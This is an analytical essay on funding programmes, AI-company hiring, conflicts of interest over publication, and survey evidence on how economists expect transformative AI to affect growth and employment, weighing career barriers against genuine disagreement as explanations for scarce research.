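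GovAI, a British research institute, hires research scholars and research fellows. Scholars hold one-year visiting posts and may do social science, policy or technical work, according to GovAI. Fellows are more experienced and have two-year contracts that GovAI may renew. They can write academic papers, but policy memos, blog posts and advice to governments also count as output. Applications for both posts closed on 16 August 2026.

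A two-year post gives a researcher enough time to finish a serious scenario study and colleagues who won't find the subject odd, but it doesn't provide the articles a university would ask for afterwards. Even if a fellow who writes memos that ministers read may have done more good than one who writes two articles, only the second will look promising to a political science department.

### Measuring the AI that exists

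The larger sums go to conventional research designs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs a programme called AI at Work. In 2026 it offered early-career economists and other quantitative social scientists up to $200,000 each for field experiments and quasi-experiments. A quasi-experiment uses an accident of timing or policy in place of random assignment, as the call-centre study did. The priorities were how workers adjust to losing their jobs to AI and how AI affects scientific productivity. Expressions of interest were due on 10 April.

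The 18 awards from 2025 include funding for tests of AI advice for pharmacies in Kenya, a copilot for blue-collar workers, and language models that people in Sierra Leone can use by text message. Judging by the titles, none of the projects studies an economy in which AI does most of the work. The closest is probably a project on "missing" structural biologists since the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AI suddenly became very good at this task, which had occupied many specialists.

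The University of Chicago invited economists to spend the spring of 2026 on campus developing experiments on AI in the workplace, offering living expenses and up to $25,000 for research. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* announces a third group of researchers, who will study how businesses adopt AI.

OpenAI's programme, the Economic Research Exchange, adds data. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to data on how people use its products. Projects last two to twelve months, so the most that one can receive is

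$$\$25{,}000 + 12 \times \$7{,}500 = \$115{,}000$$

One of OpenAI's ten suggested questions is partly about the future because it concerns which jobs are likely to change as models improve. But applicants must explain how data on the use of OpenAI's tools would help answer their question, and OpenAI strongly encourages causal identification. Records of past ChatGPT use would not help an author who wants to model an economy without human labour.

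OpenAI (2026) named the first group of researchers on 5 August, listing 14 projects by 19 people. Several are at leading American universities, but others work at Middlebury College, Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Seinan Gakuin University in Japan. OpenAI gives preference to people who have already published on the subject they propose, which makes the programme less useful to someone changing fields.

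Anthropic has shifted its research funding away from individual researchers. It used to offer awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for six-month empirical studies, and PhD students could apply. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reported a plan for 20 to 50 of these awards. Anthropic no longer takes applications for them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* announced $200 million for outside research, mostly for projects of $5 million to $30 million. The fund won't directly support anything under $1 million or accept proposals from individuals, partly because Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants at once.

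| Programme | Support | Length | Who could apply | Work it favours | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | $10,000 or more, a conference, possible data | Not stated | Graduate students and early-career researchers | Forward-looking economics | Closed in April 2025, no second call apparent |
| Center for AI Safety | $25,000 and travel | Three months | Professors, doctoral and law students, similar researchers | Forward-looking work on AI and society | First round ended in August |
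| IHS | Usually up to $5,000 | Not stated | Academic scholars | Arguments about existential risk | Priority date passed, no final deadline set |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Training, conference costs, possible seed grants | Several months | Social scientists at any career stage | New research on AI governance | Conference on 8–10 October |
| IAPS | $15,000 or $22,000 | Three months | Professionals, including academics | AI policy | Ended in August |
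| GovAI scholar | A visiting post | One year | People from many disciplines | Policy, social science or technical work | Applications closed in August |
| GovAI fellow | A job | Two years, renewable | Experienced researchers | Research for government and industry | Applications closed in August |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $200,000 | Not stated | Early-career quantitative social scientists | Field experiments and quasi-experiments | 2026 deadline passed in April |
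| University of Chicago | Living costs and up to $25,000 | One quarter | Economists | Experiments on AI at work | Closed |
| OpenAI | $25,000, $7,500 a month, and data | 2–12 months | Researchers, preferably with a record in the area | Empirical studies of AI use | First group named in August |
| Anthropic | Mostly $5–30 million | Not stated | Universities, institutes and nonprofits | Large trials and pilots | Announced in July |

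### How much reaches scenario studies

Nobody publishes a total for either kind of work, but the announced amounts differ widely. If all 20 Stripe fellows received the basic $10,000, they got $200,000 in total. A single Schmidt grant can be that large. Anthropic's smallest permitted project is five times that amount, and its whole fund is a thousand times that amount. Stripe's fellows could also study any aspect of the economics of AI, so the $200,000 did not necessarily all fund work on transformative AI.

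These ratios exaggerate the difference in how many researchers each kind of money can support. A theorist mostly needs time, while a trial also needs money for staff, surveys and often the benefit being tested. If a university runs an income pilot that gives 500 people $1,000 a month for three years, the payments alone come to $18 million, and an economist who helps run it may receive none of that as salary or time for research. By contrast, a $1 million fund could pay for 40 summers at the Center for AI Safety's rate.

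Scenario studies are therefore fairly cheap to fund. It is harder to fund a post that lasts several uninterrupted years and leads to another post, and of the programmes in the table, only GovAI's fellow positions come close to offering one.

Anthropic's fund would also support work that falls between measuring present AI and studying the future. One example is long income pilots, which would track outcomes such as family stability and how recipients spend their time, to inform scenarios in which people have an income without work. The fund also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state suddenly expands its retraining and job-search programmes to see whether they could cope with mass layoffs. These are experiments on questions that scenario studies raise, and journals would recognise the method.

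Neither an income pilot nor the fire drill can reproduce the scenario. People in an income pilot live among neighbours who go to work, and they know that the payments will end. If a participant keeps her job for those reasons, we learn little about what she would do if there were no jobs. Similarly, the retrained workers in the fire drill would look for jobs in an economy that is still hiring. Someone would have to write the scenario study to explain which results should carry over.

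### What past fellows went on to do

The best evidence comes from a similar fellowship for philosophers, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2023. The Center says it led to more than 25 papers, a special issue of a top journal, several workshops and a forthcoming book with Oxford University Press. This is the Center's own count, and some of the papers might have appeared without the fellowship. Philosophers can also publish an argument about a hypothetical case without data or a formal model, so a fellowship for economists would probably lead to fewer publications.

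GovAI says that some of its former scholars helped to define technical AI governance as a field or influenced AI companies' safety frameworks, and that others went on secondment to governments. It also lists a new organisation that builds safety evaluations. None of these examples is a social science article. GovAI says that its fellows have published in leading journals and moved into influential roles in government, industry and academia, but it doesn't say how many did each.

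Neither Stripe nor the Center for AI Safety appears to have published a list of its social science fellows, so outsiders can't easily look up their work. It is also too early to judge the fellows by journal articles. A Stripe fellow who started a paper in May 2025, took a year to write it and then waited the average 25 months at a leading economics journal would have it accepted in June 2028.

A good way to find out whether these programmes work is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and count how many in each group are still studying transformative AI five years later. A single funder with 20 fellows a year would get a very uncertain result, so several funders would need to pool their records. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used this approach to compare authors whose papers a leading AI conference had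 accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

### Economists at AI companies

AI companies now employ people for forward-looking work that universities seldom reward. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) describes an opening for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London. Storyboard18 reported an earlier advertisement for a senior economist to produce detailed simulations of economies after artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's research page *Economics* lists a study called *Scenarios for our economic future*. An economist who wants to write scenario studies full time may find it easier to get hired by an AI company than by an economics department.

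Only a few dozen economists have so far accepted jobs at the big AI companies, according to The Economist's rough count in the Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*. But they include some of the leading people in a small field. Charles Jones, who wrote *The AI Dilemma*, has joined Anthropic, where Korinek also works. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago is now Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics.

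Pay is one attraction of these companies, where even fairly junior economists can earn $300,000 a year or more. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) cites figures of up to $925,000 in total pay for senior researchers. The companies also have data that nobody else has, and their economists can publish a report within weeks and expect officials to read it. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, argues that quick publication lets policymakers act while they still have time (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, The Washington Post, 2026).

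Company data are limited as evidence of how AI affects jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of ChatGPT use can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose their job. Learning that would require watching the employer redesign its work. Inc. Russia, summarising a Financial Times report, describes a related problem. An economist at the financial technology company Ramp found that firms that made heavy use of AI increased their staff by about 10% over two years. But firms that are already growing may also be the ones that spend most on AI, and other economists can't check this without Ramp's records.

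For a scenario study, early access to new models and the people who build them matters more than the data. That access would help an economist choose assumptions, but it could also make them too ready to believe colleagues whose work and wealth depend on rapid progress.

### Institutes and governments

Research institutes offer some of the same closeness to the technology without a product to sell. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of the economists' statement, was an assistant professor in Stockholm, then worked at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI before joining METR (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). His work there includes measuring AI capabilities and modelling what happens if AI systems help to build better ones. Growth theorists have long thought about that kind of feedback, but an economics department might not see work on AI benchmarks as economics.

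Policy institutes let academics contribute without taking a full-time job. Korinek wrote a paper with Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada for the Peterson Institute for International Economics that estimates an "AI GDP" for the United States. By their measure, it grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025.

Governments also hire economists to study AI, and The Economist's article describes statistical offices and central banks as the other main employers for those who find universities uninterested in their work. The US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada track how many firms use AI, the Bank of England asks businesspeople what they expect from it, and the British government has set up an institute for AI economics. Most of this work measures present AI, but it could still help researchers who write scenario studies, because they need data to compare their early signs against.

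### The way back to a university

The senior economists at AI companies have mostly kept their university posts. Jones, Korinek, Imas and Chatterji are on leave, so they can return if they dislike the work or the restrictions. Other academics work with AI companies without leaving their universities. OpenAI has three part-time economists in residence, who hold posts at Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, and three visiting doctoral students.

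A junior economist who resigns from a university takes a bigger risk. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also took out far more patents, which suggests they were still inventing but sharing less of their work.

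If the same drop applied to an economist who normally writes two papers a year, three years at a company would produce about two papers instead of six. A hiring committee would probably notice the gap before it noticed the reports that ministers had read. However, Akcigit and colleagues studied AI researchers, most of whom work on technology that firms want to keep secret. Economists at AI companies publish quite a lot, but in company reports, which a university may not count. There seems to be no study of how many economists try to return to universities from these companies or how many succeed.

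Their absence also affects the people who stay. Tiku quotes Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, who worries that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust. When three such experts join companies within a few months, doctoral students have fewer supervisors to choose from, and editors have fewer referees without a conflict of interest.

### Who controls the findings

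Cunningham's departure from OpenAI in September 2025 is the best-known case of an economist falling out with an AI company over research. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed sources who said that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to Wired's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

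Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in technology wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but he is also unlikely to exaggerate the industry's faults. Jack Clark of Anthropic says his company publishes findings even when they reflect badly on AI. Outsiders can't properly test either claim because they don't know which papers went unpublished.

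It is unclear which result a company would want from a scenario study. The Economist expects pressure to make AI look useful and safe. Acemoglu also worries about exaggeration. According to Exame, he has said he hopes the companies don't want economists just to promote their views or "amplify the hype". A study that predicts enormous growth and mass unemployment might alarm a company's lobbyists but please its investors. Readers who correct for bias in one direction may therefore make their estimates less accurate.

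Outside researchers who take company money have more protection. OpenAI promises members of its Exchange independence in study design and analysis, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement, share intermediate findings with its economists, and coordinate publication through an OpenAI review. The review covers accuracy, privacy, the law and "appropriate context". Checking a paper for privacy is reasonable, but "appropriate context" is much vaguer, and a researcher who finds that ChatGPT reduces hiring could spend months arguing over how much the paper should discuss new jobs. The published terms don't specify who decides if the researcher and OpenAI disagree.

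A better rule would let the company remove confidential data within, say, 30 days, but not change anything else. OpenAI already asks researchers to finalize their study design as a milestone. If researchers also posted that design publicly before they saw any data, anyone could see if an unwelcome study later went unpublished.

Anthropic has a different conflict of interest, because part of its fund will test policies that the company proposed in June 2026. A trial that found one of them useless would embarrass its funder. Anthropic wants grantees to share what they learn publicly at key milestones, which should make an unfavourable result harder to suppress, and its agenda doesn't mention a right to review papers. But the company still chooses which projects to fund, and that can bias a literature even if every study in it is honest.

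The same is true of philanthropic money. The Center for AI Safety gives fellows considerable freedom over their research, but it exists to reduce the risks of AI. A fellow who decided after three months that those risks were negligible might wonder whether they would be invited back, even if the staff would be delighted to have them. Five outside partners help Schmidt Sciences find good applicants, which spreads influence over the grants a little. But one partner is Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, so some of the people involved in these grants are also involved in the NBER workshop.

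The best protection is probably to have funders who disagree with each other. An economist who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can apply to IHS, and one who thinks it is reasonable can apply to the Center for AI Safety. The second economist will now usually get about five times as much money.

Some researchers would rather take company money through an intermediary. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School who has publicly vowed never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku he would consider money from AI companies if it came through a third party. This works if the third party picks the projects and the company can't cut off the money after a bad result. It doesn't address Casper's other worry, that people adjust their research because they might later want a job at one of these companies. He said most people on his former floor at MIT had thought about working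 for Anthropic. Disclosure forms usually cover only jobs and money a researcher already has.

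## Barriers or disagreement about AI

If career and publication obstacles keep social scientists from studying transformative AI, many should be privately interested in it but publish little on it. Tenured researchers should also write about it more than their junior colleagues, since they can't lose their jobs over an odd paper. If social scientists mostly doubt that transformative AI is coming, they should give it a low probability when asked, and new fellowships should change little. They might also take the prospect seriously but think their methods are no use for studying it. In that case they could give it a high probability, but even tenured researchers would avoid the subject.

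### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on economists' beliefs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public for forecasts about the United States.

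The survey went to 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 147, or about 3%, finished it. The final sample, limited to those who met the selection criteria, had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes. Of the economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth or technological change, and two were included as prominent figures, such as Nobel laureates. About 37% had published in a top-five journal.

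Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, but the weights can't correct for interest in AI. Although the survey paid experts $100 an hour, it took eight hours on average, so anyone willing to complete it probably cares more about AI than a typical economist does.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and gave the probability that each would be the closest match:

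- Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

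An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

On average, economists gave a 38.6% chance of slow progress, 47.4% of moderate progress and 14.0% of rapid progress. Their median for rapid progress was 10%, and a quarter of them put it at 20% or more. Karger and colleagues combine company and policy respondents as "AI experts" in most of their results, and this group's median for rapid progress was 15%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, puts the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61% for economists and 62% for AI experts. So the economists who answered were hardly more sceptical about AI progress than the AI experts, though company staff alone might have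 answered differently.

The two groups differ more about what would happen to the economy. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 and of labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050. Participation was 62.6% in January 2025.

| AI progress by 2030 | Growth, economists | Growth, AI experts | Participation, economists | Participation, AI experts |
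|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| No scenario assumed | 2.5% | 3.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation under rapid AI progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest comes from an ageing population and other trends that have little to do with AI.

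Economists may be coming to expect faster progress. In February and early March 2026, another panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey, and the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance. The median was 15% among computer scientists and 23% among AI industry and policy respondents. Because the panels recruited different people, the economists' higher figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

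None of this evidence covers the views of political scientists or sociologists. The closest group in the survey is the 25 policy researchers, who work at think tanks and similar organisations. GDP forecasts would also be a poor guide to a political scientist's doubts. A comparable survey of political scientists might ask how likely governments are to stop depending on taxes from workers, and one of sociologists might ask what would happen to class if most people had no occupation. The critics who see talk of general intelligence as hype might reject the scenarios altogether, so such a survey should let them say so.

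### Doubt about the economic effects

Economists study banking crises and pandemics, which are unlikely in any given year, because these events do so much damage. If these respondents expected rapid AI progress to transform society, a 14% chance of such progress would be ample reason for some of them to write about it.

Most economists don't expect AI to be transformative. Annual growth of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise predict. That would be a large gain, but the country had a decade of faster growth as recently as 1992–2001. Since transformative AI is defined by its consequences, an economist can think very capable AI is fairly likely and transformative AI very unlikely.

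The survey allows a rough estimate of how unlikely. If progress is rapid, the economists' combined forecast gives a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed about 8.4% a year, a rate that would double the economy in less than nine years. The chance of both rapid progress and growth that fast is then

$$0.14 \times 0.10 = 0.014$$

or 1.4%. This leaves out the chance that AI reaches the same level after 2030, so the economists' overall probability of such growth is higher. Even so, it suggests a much deeper scepticism than the 14% does.

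In their written answers, economists mostly explained this by how slowly new technology spreads. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity much. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

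Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in October 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in economists' forecasts and reach the opposite conclusion. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, either about how likely rapid AI progress is or about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI. For growth in the late 2040s, disagreement about the economic effects accounts for 19.4% of the total variance, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for 0.3%. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

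*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to "disagreement about AI capabilities". This figure overstates disagreement, because nearly all of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The 0.3% also needs some care. It comes from the expression

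$$(\mu_R-\mu_S)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that economist $i$ gives to rapid progress, $\mu_R$ is the growth that economists on average expect if it happens, and $\mu_S$ is the growth they expect if it doesn't. The published figures imply a gap between $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ of about 1.4 percentage points in the late 2040s. If the gap were 14 points, the same differences of opinion about AI would produce a hundred times as much variance. Karger and colleagues' own invented example shows this. Two forecasters expect rapid progress to add roughly four and six points to growth, and the difference between scenarios then accounts for 89% of the variance.

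Economists' disagreement about AI progress makes little difference to their forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to affect growth only modestly. Cunningham could still be right about people who agree that rapid progress would cause explosive growth, since their forecasts depend heavily on how likely they think such progress is.

The method also somewhat exaggerates the disagreement about economics. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts economists who disagree about which of these to expect as disagreeing about the economy. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, and that the historical data shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

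### Extinction and the end of scarcity

Some economists may accept that AI could transform society but think that economics is of little use for studying the most extreme outcomes. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. Under that definition, economists would have nothing to study if AI killed everyone or made everything abundant. Standard measures might also stop being useful. Some of the survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote that American GDP might no longer be relevant in a radically changed world, or that the United States might no longer exist.

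Economists have written about catastrophes for decades, with mixed results. Noy and Noy praise the theory of how to value the distant future, but complain that many papers on catastrophic climate risk conclude, "rather uselessly", that a model with catastrophes justifies more prevention than a model without them. A sceptic could fairly expect papers on AI to reach similarly unhelpful conclusions.

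They make an exception for Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009. Weitzman asked how much people should give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is $C$, a standard model gives the answer

$$\beta \, E\!\left[C^{-\eta}\right]$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When $C$ is close to zero, $C^{-\eta}$ is enormous. If the probability of ruin doesn't shrink fast enough as the outcomes get worse, the average is infinite and the model would have people give up everything they have. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then stops giving usable advice. This supports the sceptics to some extent, but it took an economist to prove it, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the proof.

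Before any extinction, people also still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. Jones models the first decision as a choice of when to stop using a dangerous AI.

Advanced AI would not end scarcity completely. Even if robots could build a house for almost nothing, buyers in central London would still have to pay for the land. How the gains were shared would also depend on who owned the robots. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist in the survey expects workers to receive 45% of economic output in 2050, down from about 55% in 2025, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Economists have tools for studying how taxes, wages and ownership would affect these shares. For example, Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs asked how a planner who wanted to maximise total well-being would end work. According to Karger and colleagues'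 summary, the planner would phase out work gradually, and only for people who are less productive and get little from their jobs besides pay.

Abundance wouldn't determine who has power. A government that owned most of the AI systems could make everyone rich and still refuse to hold elections, and its citizens could no longer pressure it by threatening to strike. Political scientists can study this problem without knowing what everything will cost.

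The New York Times article *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that many economists dismiss predictions about where the economy will end up and would rather discuss how painful the change will be. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, points out that hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them. Alex Imas thinks a lot depends on speed, because a slow change gives employers time to create new roles.

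The survey also covered policies for the transition. Economists expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point in 2030, or by a full point if AI progressed rapidly. Some worried that AI would by then be improving faster than people could retrain, a possibility that a scenario study could examine.

Korinek told the newspaper that many economists avoid the more extreme possibilities, such as AI that is better than people at every task, and called this "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". He may be right that the reason is emotional, but they could also have judged that they know more about retraining than about a world without work. The "little to say" argument is a good reason for an economist not to write about life after scarcity, but it doesn't explain why so few write about the decades before then.

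### Noy and Noy's two alternatives

A reviewer of Noy and Noy's essay suggested that economists may also neglect the long-term future because they haven't heard of longtermism or have rejected it. Noy and Noy think most haven't heard of it, and they expect economists to be receptive once they have, because economists usually judge policies by adding up everyone's welfare impartially. But they think awareness alone won't be enough, since economists already ignore many questions they know to be important.

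The essay dates from 2022. Lack of awareness may still explain why few economists work on the distant future, but after the publicity of the past four years, it's a weak explanation for why few work on AI. Economists also don't need to be longtermists to care about transformative AI. If it arrives in the 2030s, it will affect people alive today.

The other suggestion is that economists study whatever governments and bodies like the World Bank want to know, and these institutions weren't asking about the long term. Noy and Noy accept that demand from policymakers matters, and think it partly explains the growth in climate economics and the surge of pandemic research in 2020 and 2021. But they think the discipline's methodological standards are the main obstacle, because most economists "would easily choose a top-5 publication over a large research grant".

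The pandemic is an awkward example for people who think barriers keep economists from studying transformative AI. Economists had the same journals and tenure rules in 2020 as in 2019, yet many changed subject within months, so obstacles evidently don't stop them when they are convinced that something huge is happening. But the pandemic also produced daily data on deaths, jobs and spending, which economists could study with their favourite methods, and transformative AI offers no such data yet. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against slow journals as the main explanation than against methodological standards.

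### Beliefs and rewards on both sides

Economists' beliefs about AI may depend on what their discipline rewards. Graduate students learn to distrust any claim without historical data behind it, and those who find this frustrating are more likely to leave. After twenty years of such work, a professor may sincerely find it absurd that growth could reach 20%. That doubt would still be partly a product of the norms that Noy and Noy describe, and removing the barriers would do little to change it for a long time.

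Superforecasters in the survey don't need to please the referees of economics journals, yet they gave rapid progress an average probability of 12.6%, slightly lower than economists did. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s if rapid progress happened was 4.0%, only half a percentage point above the economists' figure. This suggests that academic incentives aren't the main source of economists' caution. It isn't conclusive, because superforecasters tend to rely on past trends, and they earned their reputation mostly on questions about geopolitics over much shorter periods.

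The same suspicion applies to AI safety researchers. Suppose that 1,000 people read the arguments that AI is dangerous, and 100 are convinced. If half of the convinced and 1% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field has 50 people who accept the arguments and nine who don't. A survey of the field would find about 85% agreement, although the arguments persuaded only 10% of their readers. Funding can strengthen the effect if foundations worried about AI prefer applicants who share the worry. People who change their minds also have a reason to leave or keep quiet. AI company staff may find it easier to believe in rapid progress when the value of their shares depends on it.

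These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in practice is an open question. In Karger and colleagues' survey, AI experts and economists gave similar probabilities of rapid progress. This is some evidence against a large effect, but only 27 of the AI experts worked for AI companies. Experts who set aside eight hours for an academic survey may also be unusually patient with economists.

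Coefficient Giving, which has a stake in the subject, funded the survey. Karger and colleagues nevertheless reported that no group expected growth close to the 30% that some writers on transformative AI discuss, so there is no obvious sign that the funding affected the findings.

A group can agree because of selection and still be right. Relying on historical trends could both help economists' careers and lead them to accurate forecasts about AI. Many of the survey's forecasts are for 2030, so anyone can check then which group came closest.

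### Tenure, money and changes of mind

The speculative papers on AI that Noy and Noy list are mostly by prominent economists, as we would expect if career obstacles deterred others. Noy and Noy say that senior economists with secure careers are free to pursue research that the profession doesn't reward. But prominent people write more on most subjects and receive more invitations, so they might dominate the list even without such obstacles. The great majority of tenured economists have never written about transformative AI, despite their job security. Some may have spent so long on safe topics that they no longer want to change, and others may never have believed that transformative AI was coming.

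A better test would follow the same economists before and after tenure. If career barriers matter, economists who think transformative AI is fairly likely should start studying it once they have tenure, while those who think it very unlikely should not change their research. If neither group changes, fear of being denied tenure wasn't what held the first group back. Karger and colleagues already have data on their respondents' beliefs, experience and publications, but 69 economists are probably too few for a clear answer.

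Fellowships are a weak test of whether barriers or disagreement keep economists from studying transformative AI. If few economists apply, the rest may doubt that AI will be transformative, or they may believe it and still want a top-five article more than a grant. If many apply, some may come for the money and write about whatever the funder will accept. An offer from a leading journal would be more informative. Suppose one of the top five announced a special issue on economies in which AI does most of the work, and promised to send every competent paper to referees. If few economists submitted anything, even after a couple of years, doubt or unsuitable methods would explain the lack of research much better than barriers would.

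Signs of private interest are also hard to interpret. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed the "We Must Act Now" statement, but signing a statement takes far less time than writing a paper. An economist can sincerely think that somebody should study transformative AI and still prefer to study trade.

The timing of economists' changes of mind somewhat supports the disagreement explanation. Imas told the New York Times that he was on the sceptical side when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that he began to think of AI as a possible "industrial revolution-scale event" in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. According to the same article, other economists changed their minds in early 2026, after trying AI agents and tools that write code. These economists had seen the technology improve, but in the meantime economics journals hadn't become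 much faster and tenure committees hadn't started to reward scenario studies.

A few interviews can't show how common this is, and new grants and workshops appeared over some of the same period. But Imas changed his mind before most of these appeared, and he now works on the subject at Google DeepMind rather than in an ordinary academic career.
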